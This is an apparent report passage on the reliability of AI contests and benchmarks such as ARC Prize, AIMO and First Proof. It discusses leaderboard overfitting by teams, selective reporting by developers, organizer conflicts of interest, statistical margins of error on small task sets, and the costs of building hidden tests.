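The attack needs nearly 10,000 submissions, so a limit of a few per day would stop it. Chaibub Neto and colleagues wanted a method that works without such a limit, because honest teams also need feedback. They suggest replacing the actual score with the average score over many random resamples of the test data. This blurs small differences and resisted the attack better in their experiments, but organizers have to choose the amount of blur carefully, because the attack still works if there is too little and the score becomes useless if there is too much.

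Kaggle uses a simpler defence. According to Blum and Hardt, it limits how often teams can submit and, to some extent, how precisely it reports scores, and it decides the prizes on separate data. The submission limit only works if each team has one account. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) quotes the organizers of ToothFairy2, a contest on dental scans, who found several accounts with identical scores across many test cases. Independently trained models would almost never produce such matches. The organizers asked for an explanation, got no reply and removed the duplicates. The Ladder is also vulnerable to duplicate accounts if it keeps a separate record for each one.

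### Little overfitting in 120 Kaggle contests

The theory describes the worst case. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined what teams do in practice by comparing public and private scores in 120 Kaggle contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. If teams had overfitted, their public scores should have been higher than their private ones.

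In most cases, public scores weren't much higher than private ones. Roelofs and colleagues looked most closely at 34 contests scored by the number of correct answers. The average gap between public and private scores was mostly within 2 points, and the private scores were higher about as often as the public ones. The best 10% of submissions should show the most overfitting, since their teams had probably tuned them the most. In two of the four largest contests, these submissions had gaps of about 1 point, and in one of those two the private scores were higher.

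Five contests had larger gaps. In two, the organizers had not split the data randomly, so the public and private examples differed in kind. The other three had small tests of 300 to 500 examples in total. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting, though they say a firm recommendation would need more research.

These results seem to contradict the stories told about Kaggle contests. The best known is from 2014, when almost 2,000 people tried to pick out decays of the Higgs boson from other simulated particle collisions. Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin (2020) recount in *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* that Lubos Motl's team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth. The team said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. When the organizers plotted the team's score against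 one of those settings, the public curve had a sharp peak that was missing from the private curve.

The winner, Gabor Melis, had a much flatter public curve. He credited his success to careful cross-validation, which means repeatedly holding back part of the training data as a test. When the organizers later recalculated the ranking on many random resamples of the data, Melis's first place was secure, but the second and third teams could easily have swapped places.

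The story is compatible with the study because the top ten teams in the Higgs contest were so close together that a small drop in score was enough to lose seven places. Roelofs and colleagues left changes of rank out of their analysis for this reason. Overfitting that lowers a team's score by 1 point hardly matters to someone judging how good the program is, but it can easily lose the team a prize. In this case the private ranking also worked as Kaggle intended, because the team that had tuned its entry to the public data did not win.

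Roelofs and colleagues go further and question whether limiting the reuse of test data makes results more reliable. They think differences between the test data and the data a program is later used on are a more pressing problem. Some later contests support this view. In the Optiver contest, which Bönisch and Losaria describe, teams predicted closing share prices. Public scores became almost perfect, while scores on prices from after the deadline barely improved.

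### From 10,000 examples to 50 problems

ARC's private set has 120 tasks and AIMO's has 50, far fewer than the suggested 10,000. There is little evidence on tests of this size, and it is mixed.

Some of the evidence is reassuring. Roelofs and colleagues list one contest with only 50 public and 50 private examples, which received 1,770 submissions and is not among the five with large gaps between public and private scores. In another contest, the two scores agreed closely despite 35,247 submissions. The paper's appendix lists 696 examples in that contest's public test, but the main text lists 249,344. If the smaller number is right, this is good evidence that a fairly small test can stay reliable under heavy use. Still, a few small contests could have had small gaps by luck.

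Other cases are less reassuring. Bönisch and Losaria describe a brain-scan contest with about 310 samples, in which the scores were nearly indistinguishable from those of random entries. The gap between public and private scores was unusually large, probably because the data contained so little real signal.

In *MS MARCO*, Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2021) give a closer comparison from a test of search engines. They ranked entries on 5,793 public queries and kept another 45 private. When they resampled the public queries 1,000 times, the top entry stayed first in 91% of the samples. On the private queries, the same entry typically came between third and sixth, depending on how they scored the results. With only 45 queries, the drop may just be noise. It could also be overfitting, though the group behind the entry had submitted only twice, while others had submitted up to 12 times.

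Craswell and colleagues also warn that a whole community can overfit even when each team is limited to a few submissions. Groups share code and ideas, and the ones that scored well on this set of queries spread. The same thing happens in AIMO when competitors copy the best public program.

The programs in the older contests gave the same answer every time, and a change that helped on thousands of public examples would usually help on the private ones. The typical ARC or AIMO entry is built on a language model, and its answers vary from run to run, so a team that compares two versions with one run each will often keep the worse one. The team's public score can then keep rising while its program stays the same or gets worse.

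The findings of Roelofs and colleagues therefore don't show that the public leaderboards of ARC or AIMO are accurate. The final rankings are more reliable, because teams get no feedback from the private tasks until the contest is over. The best of many entries can still be lucky, as in the example with 100 programs, but teams can't use a lucky score on the private tasks to decide what to change during the contest.

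An organizer loses this protection if it reuses private tasks year after year, as happened with ARC's old 100-task set. Cioppa and colleagues say that repeatedly reporting scores on one set slowly leaks information, even if the tasks stay secret. AIMO, First Proof and the Konwinski Prize avoid this leak by using new tasks in every contest. Craswell and colleagues call a single attempt on new tasks the best protection against reuse, and rate public leaderboards somewhat lower.

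### Who enters, and who says so

Rules for running a test don't affect developers who don't enter. OpenAI was the only large company to enter First Proof's second batch. Others may have tried similar problems privately and disliked the results, or they may have had other priorities. Outsiders can't tell. Some had no choice, since the rules excluded Google's Aletheia, and Anthropic's storage terms kept Claude Fable 5 off the ARC leaderboard for months.

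Selective entry distorts comparisons between models. The winner is only the best of the entrants, but headline writers can easily present it as the best AI in the world. Selective entry can also make AI as a whole look stronger than it is if only confident developers take part, or weaker if the leading developers don't. It doesn't inflate the score of a model that enters, provided that the tasks are new.

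Developers can also choose which contest results to publicize after seeing them. If ten developers with equally good models all enter the same ten contests, each has a 65% chance of winning at least one by luck. Most of them could truthfully advertise a victory. Readers can correct for this by checking how the same model did in every other contest it entered, but only if the organizers publish full rankings under recognizable names.

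Kaggle's rankings are complete, but competitors often use nicknames. The third-placed competitor in the Higgs contest called themselves "nhlx5haze". A company could enter under a name like that and reveal its identity only after doing well. Its bad results would be public, but nobody would connect them with the company.

Cruz and Aji propose an annual "olympiad" for language models that would make selective reporting harder. Developers would commit to a fixed version of their model before anyone outside a small committee had seen the tasks or knew what type they were. The organizers would run every entry with the same harness and later publish the tasks and the code. This would stop a developer from choosing the best of several runs. The protection would be stronger if developers could not withdraw after entering and the organizers published every score.

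Cruz and Aji acknowledge that nobody has yet run such an event. Companies with strong reputations might refuse to enter on these terms, because a company that already leads has little to gain from a public test it might lose.

### Choices that pass to the organizer

The format shifts choices from developers to the organizer, whose decisions can also make a model look good or bad. Cruz and Aji call this moving the "benchmark lottery" upstream. If there are only a few tasks, the ranking may depend on which abilities the organizing committee happened to include.

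Faulty tasks can have the same effect. Cruz and Aji cite a study that corrected errors in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of mistakes on the original set, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the corrected one. An organizer using the original problems would have reported a tie without intending to help Llama.

Organizers also tend to choose tasks that current models fail, because they learn little from a test that every model passes. First Proof's contributors tried their problems on several commercial models beforehand, and the ARC Prize Foundation has twice replaced its benchmark with a harder one. This makes sense for measuring future progress, but quoting the low scores as a fair sample of what AI can do is cherry-picking that understates its abilities.

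The date of a test also matters, because a company will do better against its rivals the week after it launches a new model than the week before. In Game Arena's November ranking, the newest models did not yet have poker results.

Unplanned decisions are harder to judge. For example, First Proof accepted a retry from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the ARC Prize Foundation seems to have made an exception to its spending limit for GPT-6 Astra. Both decisions are defensible, but an organizer who makes them after seeing some results could favour one entrant without noticing.

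Cruz and Aji suggest several safeguards:

- **A published fingerprint of the tasks.** Before the test, the organizers encrypt the tasks and publish a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters it. Outsiders can later check that the organizers didn't swap any tasks.
- **Rules for accidents.** The organizers announce in advance when they will allow a retry and how they will treat a timeout. If they find a bug in the harness, they fix it and run every entry again.
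- **Separate roles.** Different people choose the tasks, run the models and write the report. People who contribute tasks don't enter models.
- **Results for each task.** Readers can then see whether a few unusual tasks decided the ranking.

A fingerprint proves that the tasks haven't changed since the organizers published it, but not that they chose the tasks fairly or that nobody leaked them. Outsiders still have to trust the people involved on those points, and it helps if those people have no stake in who wins.

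### Google as host and competitor

Google has a stake in Game Arena because it owns Kaggle and its Gemini models compete there. The Tech Outlook's *Google introduces Kaggle Game Arena* reports that Kaggle designed the games and harnesses with Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini. When Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the chess ranking in February 2026, Kelly presented this on Google's blog as a sign of how quickly the models had improved.

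Google could gain an advantage without changing any results. Its staff could know which game comes next and train a model for it before other companies hear about the game. They could choose games that suit Gemini, or add a new Gemini model when the timing favors it. They could also be quicker to notice when a harness causes problems for their own models than for another company's.

There is no direct evidence that any of this has happened, and some results suggest otherwise, such as Gemini 4 Carbon's last place at Dots and Boxes. The harness update in September 2026 also corrected a fault that had probably held back Anthropic's models. But until then the fault had affected the ranking as deliberate bias would have, and outsiders could not easily tell the two apart.

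Google cites the open-source harnesses and the all-play-all ranking as safeguards, and both offer real protection. Because the arena has no secret tasks, another group could download the software, pay for access to the models and replay some of the matches, which isn't possible with ARC's private puzzles. If the replayed matches gave clearly different ratings, Google would have to explain why.

Open code shows how a harness works, but not which other games and harnesses the designers tried and rejected. An outside committee could choose the games and announce them to all developers on the same day. Kaggle could also publish a list of rejected games with early results for each, so readers could check whether Gemini had done badly at them.

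Even then, any developer could give the arena a better version of its model than its customers get, because all the leading models run on their developers' servers. Cruz and Aji suggest asking a model the same question twice to detect changes during a test, but they admit that this can't reveal hidden tools behind a company's service. They would therefore report results for closed models separately, with less confidence than results for models that the organizers run themselves.

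Google's position matters less in the ARC, AIMO and Konwinski contests. Kaggle hosts them too, but other organizations set the tasks and rules, and closed models like Gemini can't enter. Some teams build on Gemma, Google's open model, so Google still has a small interest in the outcome.

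## What 10, 50 or 120 tasks can establish

A score based on only a few tasks can be a poor guide to a system's ability, even if it is free of cherry-picking. First Proof sets ten problems per batch, AIMO ranks its entries on 50, ARC-AGI-2's private set has 120 tasks, and ARC-AGI-3's has 55 games.

### The margin of error on one score

Suppose a system would solve a share p of all the tasks of some kind, and an organizer picks n of them at random. The score will differ from p by luck, typically by about one standard error:

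```
SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )
```

Since p is unknown, people usually substitute the score. For NemoSkills, which won the 2025 AIMO contest with 34 out of 50, this gives a standard error of √(0.68 × 0.32 / 50), or 6.6 percentage points. The textbook 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 55% to 81%. Halving its width would take four times as many problems.

The textbook interval is unreliable on small tests. For a system that solves ten tasks out of ten, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though the system might fail other tasks. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports 80,000 simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions, on systems whose true ability was known. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

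They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which contains every value of p that would put the observed score within 1.96 standard errors. The difference is that it works out the standard error from that p instead of from the score. If s is the score and z is 1.96, the interval runs between:

```
( s + z²/2n ± z √( s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )
```

| Entry | Score | Tasks | Standard error | Wilson interval |
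|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, First Proof, June 2026 | 6/10 | 10 | 15.5 points | 31% to 83% |
| NemoSkills, AIMO, 2025 | 34/50 | 50 | 6.6 points | 54% to 79% |
| Fields Model, ARC-AGI-2, 2026 | 91.25% | 120 | 2.6 points | 85% to 95% |

A score of ten out of ten now gives a sensible interval of 72% to 100%. If every value of p was equally likely beforehand, the Bayesian interval for six out of ten is also 31% to 83%.

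The ARC score includes some half credits, so the last interval may be slightly too wide. Miller (2024) notes in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that the simple formula tends to overstate the error when tasks can earn fractions of a point. But all three intervals treat the tasks as independent, which can make them too narrow.

### These tasks, another run, or new tasks

Whether the interval matters depends on the reader's question. The table uses Nitarach's AIMO program, which averaged 39.3 out of 50 over repeated runs.

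| Question | What could change the answer | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| How many of these 50 problems did it solve in this run? | Only a marking error | 0 |
| How many would it solve in another run on the same problems? | Random choices and timing | 1.7 problems |
| How many would it solve out of 50 new problems of the same kind? | Random choices, timing and the selection of problems | 2.9 problems |

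The figure of 2.9 for new problems comes from the standard error formula, √(50 × 0.786 × 0.214). Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the sources of noise using the fact that their variances (squared standard deviations) add. Here reruns account for 1.7² out of 2.9², or about a third of the variance. The rest must come from the selection of problems, which rerunning the same 50 would not reveal.

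A prize depends only on the tasks in the contest. Fields Model passed ARC's 85% target by scoring 91.25% on the contest's 120 tasks. The Wilson interval for that score starts at 84.8%, so the model's true rate on new tasks could conceivably be just under the target, but that is no reason to withhold the prize. Marking can still be disputed, and one verdict in First Proof is worth ten points.

Someone who wants to know whether a program is reliable on a fixed set of problems, such as Wang's example of a driving test whose questions are all public, needs only the variation between reruns. Most people who quote a contest score are interested in something broader, such as how good a system is at olympiad mathematics, and they need the full interval. Wang criticizes Terminal-Bench, a test of AI agents with fewer than 100 tasks, for basing its confidence intervals on reruns alone.

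The interval also assumes that the organizer drew the tasks at random from a larger pool. Abouzaid and colleagues instead chose the First Proof problems to balance fields of mathematics, places and perceived difficulty, and most contributors worked in the United States. The range of 31% to 83% therefore applies, at best, to further problems that the same people would choose in the same way, not to research mathematics in general.

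### Two entries on the same tasks

Suppose one AIMO entry solves 34 problems and another solves 31. The intervals for the two scores overlap almost completely, but comparing them wastes information, because both programs faced the same problems. A paired comparison looks at each problem separately:

| | Second entry solved it | Second entry failed |
|---|---|---|
| **First entry solved it** | 27 | 7 |
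| **First entry failed** | 4 | 12 |

The 39 problems on which the entries agree don't help to separate them. If the entries were equally good, each of the other 11 would be a coin toss between them. The chance of 7 or more heads in 11 tosses is 562/2,048, or 27%. Doubling this, to count equally lopsided results in the other direction, gives a p-value of 0.55, so two equally good programs with 11 disagreements would differ by at least three problems more often than not.

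By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence of a real difference. If two entries differ on 11 problems, the better one must win at least ten of them to reach that threshold. A lead of five problems or fewer can never reach it, however long the test, because even five wins and no losses give a p-value of 2/32, or 0.0625. So the difference between ProofCouncil's six passes and Momus's one in the June First Proof results is not statistically significant.

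Testing both AIMO entries on the same 50 problems, called pairing, still helps. The standard error of the gap between them is 6.6 points, compared with 9.5 if they had faced different sets of 50 problems. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many tests the paired standard error of the gap is about the same as the ordinary standard error of one model's score, and in this example the two are nearly equal.

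The rule is useful when a reader has only the totals. In the results from ARC Prize (2025), NVARC leads the ARChitects by 7.5 points, 24.03% to 16.53%. The rule gives a standard error of 3.9 points, so the lead is 1.9 standard errors, just under the usual threshold of 1.96. The ARChitects' lead over third-place MindsAI is only about 1.1 standard errors. The prizes went to the right teams under the competition's rules, but the order could easily have been different on another 120 puzzles.

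Lower ranks are even less certain. When Craswell and colleagues resampled the 5,793 public queries in their search contest, the fifth-placed entry stayed fifth in only 23% of the samples. AIMO's 2026 competition ranked over 4,000 teams by their average score across two runs on 50 problems, which allows at most 101 different scores.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

An organizer can work out in advance how large a test has to be. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. Miller's formula then comes to:

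```
n = 7.85 × v / d²
```

Here d is the gap to detect, as a fraction, and v is the variance of the difference between the two entries' scores on a single task. For entries of similar ability, v is roughly the share of tasks that only one of them solves, which was 11/50, or 0.22, in the AIMO example.

| Comparison | v | Tasks to detect 10 points | Tasks to detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different tasks for each entry | 0.455 | about 360 | about 1,430 |
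| Same tasks, one run each | 0.22 | about 170 | about 690 |
| Same tasks, many runs each | 0.11 | about 90 | about 350 |

The first row assumes that both entries solve about 65% of tasks, and the last assumes that half the variance in the second row comes from reruns. If the two entries' results again differ on 22% of tasks, a test of 50 tasks can reliably detect a gap of about 19 points, and a test of 120 can detect a gap of about 12. On ten tasks, the leader has to be at least six tasks ahead.

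Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which 969 are enough to detect a 3-point gap. But the example's assumptions make v equal to 1/12, not the 1/9 used in the calculation, so about 730 questions would be enough. That is still six times the size of ARC's private set.

Small tests are also a problem outside competitions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study of GLUE, a standard collection of language tests, which found many of them too small to confirm the improvements researchers had reported. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines eight sets of prompts for testing whether models behave safely. If one model gives unsafe answers 1% of the time and another 0.5%, the sets' chances of detecting the difference range from 15% to 59%. Reaching an 80% chance would take about 3,700 prompts per model.

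The same paper points out that a test too small to compare two models can still be large enough to put a limit on one model's success rate. First Proof's October batch is a rough example. The system built on an open model solved none of the ten problems, which gives a Wilson interval with an upper end of 28%. This is good evidence that the system would fail on most problems of this kind, although ten problems are too few to distinguish it from a system that solves 10%.

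### Tasks that resemble each other

Two tasks that need the same trick provide less information than two unrelated ones, because a system will tend to solve both or neither. If tasks come in groups of m, and the results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of tasks is:

```
n / ( 1 + (m − 1)ρ )
```

Each ARC-AGI-3 game has at least six levels, so the 55 private games contain at least 330. If results on levels of the same game had a correlation of 0.8, the 330 levels would provide only as much information as 66 independent ones. Counting games is safer than counting levels, especially because a player can't reach a later level without finishing the earlier ones.

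Miller measured the effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so the test was about as informative as one with 1,030 unrelated questions. ARC's puzzles have no such obvious groups, but the same designers wrote many of them and may have favoured certain kinds of rules. If the 120 tasks formed 40 groups of three, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, they would be as informative as 60 independent tasks, and the interval for Fields Model would widen to between 81% and 96%.

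Miller's correction works best when there are many groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, its intervals were too narrow on small tests, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups performed well at every test size.

### Remedies and their limits

Repeating the runs is the easiest remedy, since it needs no new tasks. In one of Miller's examples, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable gap on a 198-question test from 13.2 points to 7.5. (Correcting the slip in v changes these figures to about 12.9 and 6.8.) Wang found that differences between reruns usually account for more of the variation in a comparison of two models than the selection of questions does, because pairing cancels out much of the effect of question difficulty.

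Averaging repeated runs does much less to reduce the uncertainty in a single program's score on new tasks. For Nitarach's program, averaging two runs would reduce the standard deviation from 2.9 problems to 2.6, and even an unlimited number of runs would leave it at about 2.3. Two runs on 50 problems are not equivalent to 100 independent results, because the second run adds no new problems.

Making a program less random doesn't solve this either. Miller considers a model whose chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 100% across true-or-false questions. If someone sets the model to always give its likelier answer, every rerun gives the same score, but Miller calculates that the variance due to the selection of questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance was already 1/4 before the change, so a score from one run predicts performance on new questions no better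 than before.

Paired analysis requires no additional runs, but it needs each entry's result on each task. It can't compare winners from different years, because they faced different tasks, and it can't make up for a lack of tasks on which two entries' results differ. It also doesn't give each entry on a leaderboard a single margin of error, because the margin depends on which two entries are being compared. According to Wang, Elo ratings have the same difficulty because they combine the matches between two entries with their matches against everyone else.

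A test can also fail to distinguish models if its tasks are all too hard or too easy. Adamczewski and Bloom picked 68 of 652 open Erdős problems for their interest and difficulty, and GPT-6 Astra solved about two while four other models solved none. Two wins and no losses give a p-value of 0.5, so the test can't rank the five models. Tasks of graded difficulty would leave some near each model's limit, where results differ. But those tasks may be only a small part of the test, and which tasks are near the limit changes as models improve.

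Some statistical methods estimate the difficulty of each question so that a few well-chosen questions can replace many. Wang reports that this has worked poorly for language models because their answers vary too much from run to run for a few questions to give reliable results.

For small, hard tests, Wang suggests getting more information from each task. First Proof does this by grading solutions on a four-step scale instead of pass or fail. The count of seven solved problems in June leaves out two more for which the referees thought at least one solution might be repairable with substantial work. But however finely the solutions are graded, a batch of ten problems may still happen to suit one system.

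ProofCouncil passed six problems in June and nine in October. Pooling the contests gives a larger sample, and 15 out of 20 has an interval of 53% to 89%, but the pooled score averages two different systems on two sets of problems because ProofCouncil switched to newer models in between.

Pooling comparisons made within each contest makes more sense than pooling whole scores. Both batches tested ProofCouncil beside OpenAI's leading public model running alone. At best, ProofCouncil did better than the model on four problems and worse on one, which gives a p-value of 0.375. Twenty problems are too few to establish that the harness helps, although it probably does. To pool whole scores properly, First Proof would have to freeze a system and run it on several future batches.

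### When a few tasks are enough

Small tests can reveal very large differences. In October ProofCouncil solved nine problems and the system built on an open model solved none, which gives a p-value of 0.004. If an old system fails every task and a new one solves them all, six tasks are enough to bring the p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The winning ARC-AGI-2 score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. The Wilson intervals are 17% to 32% and 85% to 95%, and they would stay far apart even after allowing for similar puzzles or a lucky winner. The test has enough tasks to show that the best entry improved greatly in a year, but not enough to reliably separate two entries a few points apart.

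A single task can be enough to show that a system can do something at all. Wang gives the example of a model that solves an important open problem, where nobody would object to a sample size of one because success by luck was so unlikely. People should still check how the model solved the problem and whether it had memorized the solution. Failure on such a problem provides almost no information, because everyone expected it.

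GPT-6 Astra's solutions to two Erdős problems are real achievements by this standard, because a computer checked the proofs and no earlier solutions were known. They show that the model can sometimes solve open problems without help. Its success rate on similar problems is much less certain, with an interval from about 1% to 10%.

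## What the format costs and what it leaves unmeasured

More tasks would make the scores more precise, but new tasks are expensive to write and check, and many stay useful for only a short time. Prizes are the most visible cost. In 2025, more than 390 machine-learning contests offered about $16 million in prizes, an average of roughly $41,000 each. ARC Prize offered $2 million in 2026.

### Making 135 games

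The ARC Prize Foundation set up its own studio to make the games for ARC-AGI-3. A developer described each idea for colleagues to review, then built a prototype and tested it within the team before members of the public played it. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, thinking of ideas was often harder than programming them. The public tested 414 candidate games, of which the foundation kept 135.

The players spent 90 minutes at a testing centre in San Francisco and received $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they solved. The paper reports 486 players and 2,893 attempts. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, where 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded. If each player came once and 42% of all attempts succeeded, the foundation paid the players about $68,000, or $500 for each game it kept.

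The developers probably cost much more. The paper's acknowledgments list 17 of them but don't give their pay. If each candidate game took one developer a week, at $2,000 per week, the games would have cost $828,000 to make.

Other benchmarks have used less human testing. *VISTA* (2026), a paper about a harness for visual games, describes how AI GameStore recruited 106 people online to play ten games each, with two minutes per game. That is about 35 hours of play, compared with 428 for ARC-AGI-3. But half of the successful attempts at ARC-AGI-3 games took longer than 8.1 minutes, so a two-minute limit would have made many solvable games look impossible.

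Checking also continues after release. After people had submitted nearly a million results on the public games, the foundation noticed a level in which one unlucky early choice could make it impossible to finish in the fewest possible actions. It changed its baseline from the second-best human result to the median so that luck would matter less.

### Staff, computing and unpaid work

The start-up investor Y Combinator's profile *ARC Prize Foundation* lists a team of four and job openings that pay $150,000 to $250,000. At those rates, four salaries would total $600,000 to $1 million a year.

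The foundation's 2024 tax return, which Siviq reproduces on its website about nonprofits, shows only $290,559 in spending over the foundation's first eight months. This included $147,159 in awards and $77,465 for testing models, but no salaries. An outside party paid the foundation's full-time president, so the accounts leave out a large part of the cost.

Testing has since become much more expensive. ARC Prize reports costs of $17,332 to $48,090 for each of eight configurations of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The total is about $226,000, more than three-quarters of the foundation's total spending in 2024.

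| Cost | Case | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes | ARC Prize, 2026 | Nearly $1 million paid, out of $2 million offered |
| Test players | ARC-AGI-3 | About $68,000 (estimate) |
| Staff | ARC Prize Foundation | $600,000 to $1 million a year (estimate) |
| Computing for one model at one setting | GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | $17,332 to $48,090 |
| Computing for all Kaggle entries | ARC-AGI-2, 2025 | At most $758,000 |
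| Computing for four systems | First Proof, June 2026 | $9,116 |
| Expert marking | First Proof, June 2026 | Up to 120 reviews |

The Kaggle figure assumes that all 15,154 entries used the full $50 of computing that ARC Prize allows. Many must have crashed or finished early, so the true cost was lower.

Entrants do most of the work without pay. Faisal reports nearly $1 million in awards for 2026, or about $10 for each of the 98,208 entries. If the average team worked for only 20 hours, the 8,466 teams would have put in about 169,000 hours, or 85 years of full-time work. Money can't be the only attraction, since the first Kaggle contest on ARC drew 913 teams in 2020 and offered $20,000.

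### Who pays

Kaggle, which Google owns, supplies the processors for its contests. XTX Markets funds the AIMO prizes, and Andy Konwinski put up his own money for his prize. None of them sells a model that could win these contests, although Google's open Gemma models can be used in an entry.

The ARC Prize Foundation depends partly on funding from the companies whose models it tests. It announced that five leading AI developers were sponsoring the development of ARC-AGI-3, and that a panel of academics would audit its testing. The conference organizer AI Engineer lists contributions of $1 million from xAI and $2 million from Ndea, the AI company of the foundation's two founders.

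ARC Prize's policy is that sponsors get no access to hidden tasks and no special influence over its benchmarks. But its donor page, *Contribute to Open AI Progress*, says that select donors may join advisory groups and contribute to the criteria for the next benchmark, which is hard to reconcile with the policy. A company could benefit from knowing early what kind of ability the next test will measure, even if it never saw a hidden game. There is no sign that xAI's money bought a better score, since its model came last of the four at the launch of ARC-AGI-3.

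Entrants sometimes pay for computing too. In 2024, ARC Prize let them spend up to $10,000 on a run with commercial models. According to *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, it would refund at most $2,500 of this, and only for a new high score, partly to encourage entrants to make their programs cheaper to run.

### The price of one usable score

In 2025 ARC Prize paid $50,000 for the five highest scores on ARC-AGI-2. Those prizes and computing together cost up to about $808,000 for 1,455 teams, or $555 per team. But only three teams scored above 10%, so each score that was informative about the state of the art cost up to $269,000, excluding the cost of writing the tasks.

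Testing a commercial model on the same kind of task is far cheaper. Gemini 3 Pro cost $0.81 per task, or $97 for 120 hidden tasks. Keeping the tasks secret adds almost nothing to the cost of a run, since a published benchmark of the same size would cost the same to run. The costs differ mainly in how many results the expense of creating the tasks is spread over.

Suppose a set of 120 tasks costs $120,000 to make. If the organizer keeps it hidden and retires it after 60 results, the set costs $2,000 per result. If it is public and researchers produce 3,000 results, it costs $40 per result. Adding the $97 cost of each run brings the total to $2,097 for a hidden result and $137 for a public one.

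On these numbers a hidden result costs 15 times as much as a public one, so public tests cost less per sound score unless fewer than one in 15 of their scores is sound. This comparison overstates the value of public tests, because nobody can tell which of their scores are sound. A developer checking daily whether a change helped can still use them, since contamination affects the old and new versions about equally. But contamination can differ between two companies' models, so someone choosing between them may find a hidden result worth the extra $2,000.

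### How quickly tasks lose their value

Each ARC set has lasted less time than the one before. ARC-AGI-1 came out in 2019, and o3-preview did very well on it five years later, in December 2024. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, and the teams that passed 85% had submitted their programs by November 2026, 20 months later. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 reached 99.9% less than six months after its launch.

Exposure can make tasks unusable even sooner than progress in AI makes them too easy. The tasks in three competitions were fit for only one contest each. AIMO Prize writes 110 problems for each contest, First Proof publishes its solutions after each batch, and the Konwinski Prize's issues already had public fixes when the programs ran.

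Old tasks still have some value. No team on Kaggle has come close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3, so its private games can still show which small offline programs are better. Even ARC-AGI-1 is useful for studying how much a program can learn from little data. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small model from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card, and it solved 44% of the public evaluation tasks.

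Replacing a set of tasks gets harder each time. Each new game has to differ from all the earlier ones, be hard to win by random play, and be solvable by people but not by current models. The range of such tasks shrinks as models improve. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet said in December 2024 that artificial general intelligence will have arrived when it is impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

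Faisal reports that the foundation plans ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Such tasks could be hard to mark, because a program can't easily judge a new idea without a known solution to compare it with.

Hidden tasks also limit researchers outside the contests. *Schema* (2026), a paper about a system that learns a game by writing a program to describe it, uses only the 25 public games because the foundation doesn't release the others for general academic use. Yet the foundation says scores on the public games are not a valid measure of progress. A research group can therefore publish a score the foundation won't accept, or enter the contest and work within its hardware limits.

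### Only work that someone can mark

Programs grade the answers in most of these contests, while First Proof relies on specialists, who may be among the few people able to find the mistakes. Much useful work can't be graded well either way. For example, no quick check can show whether a business plan was wise, and two good editors may disagree about an essay.

Contests use tasks that can be marked automatically, which probably makes their scores too optimistic as a guide to other work. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that current reasoning models can automate an area when they have enough knowledge of it and can get exact feedback on whether an answer is right. Automatic marking provides that feedback, so models can also be trained on tasks similar to those in the contest. They are therefore likely to be better at contest tasks than at equally difficult work that is harder to mark.

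A contest could include harder-to-mark work by paying a panel of judges. If 1,000 teams each submitted 50 answers, and two judges each spent an hour on every answer, the judging would take 100,000 hours. The organizer could instead have the judges mark only the ten best teams, but would need some automatic test to choose those ten.

### Rules that exclude the strongest systems

ARC Prize's limits on internet access and hardware keep commercial models and the largest open ones out of its Kaggle contests. In 2025 the ARC-AGI-2 winner scored 30 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness, but the gap has since narrowed. ARC Prize lists 95.8% for GPT-6.2, 94.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 93.8% for Claude Fable 5.2, a few points above Chen's 91.25%. The exact gap is uncertain because the hidden sets differ.

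The gap was wider on ARC-AGI-3, where Tufa Labs won with 72.56% and several commercial models scored above 97% in their best configurations. Someone who knew only the Kaggle results would have underestimated the best AI in both years, and would have found it hard to guess by how much.

The foundation sets these limits because it wants methods that anyone can run cheaply and counts efficiency as part of intelligence. But the limits apply only to the scored run. Before submitting its model, a team can train it on as much hardware as it can afford, as NVARC did with millions of examples. A student with one graphics card gets the same twelve hours on Kaggle but can't train on that scale beforehand.

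### A small model with 35.69%

Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard in 2026, compared with 31% for Gemini 3 Pro on the same hidden set a year earlier. Unlike Gemini, the small model almost certainly can't hold a conversation, translate a letter or write software.

The same score therefore supports different conclusions about the two systems. Google built Gemini for many purposes, so its 31% is some evidence of an ability that could be useful for other tasks. The small model's score mainly shows that a program made for these puzzles can solve a third of them without broad knowledge. Tuning may also have raised that score, because it comes from the public leaderboard.

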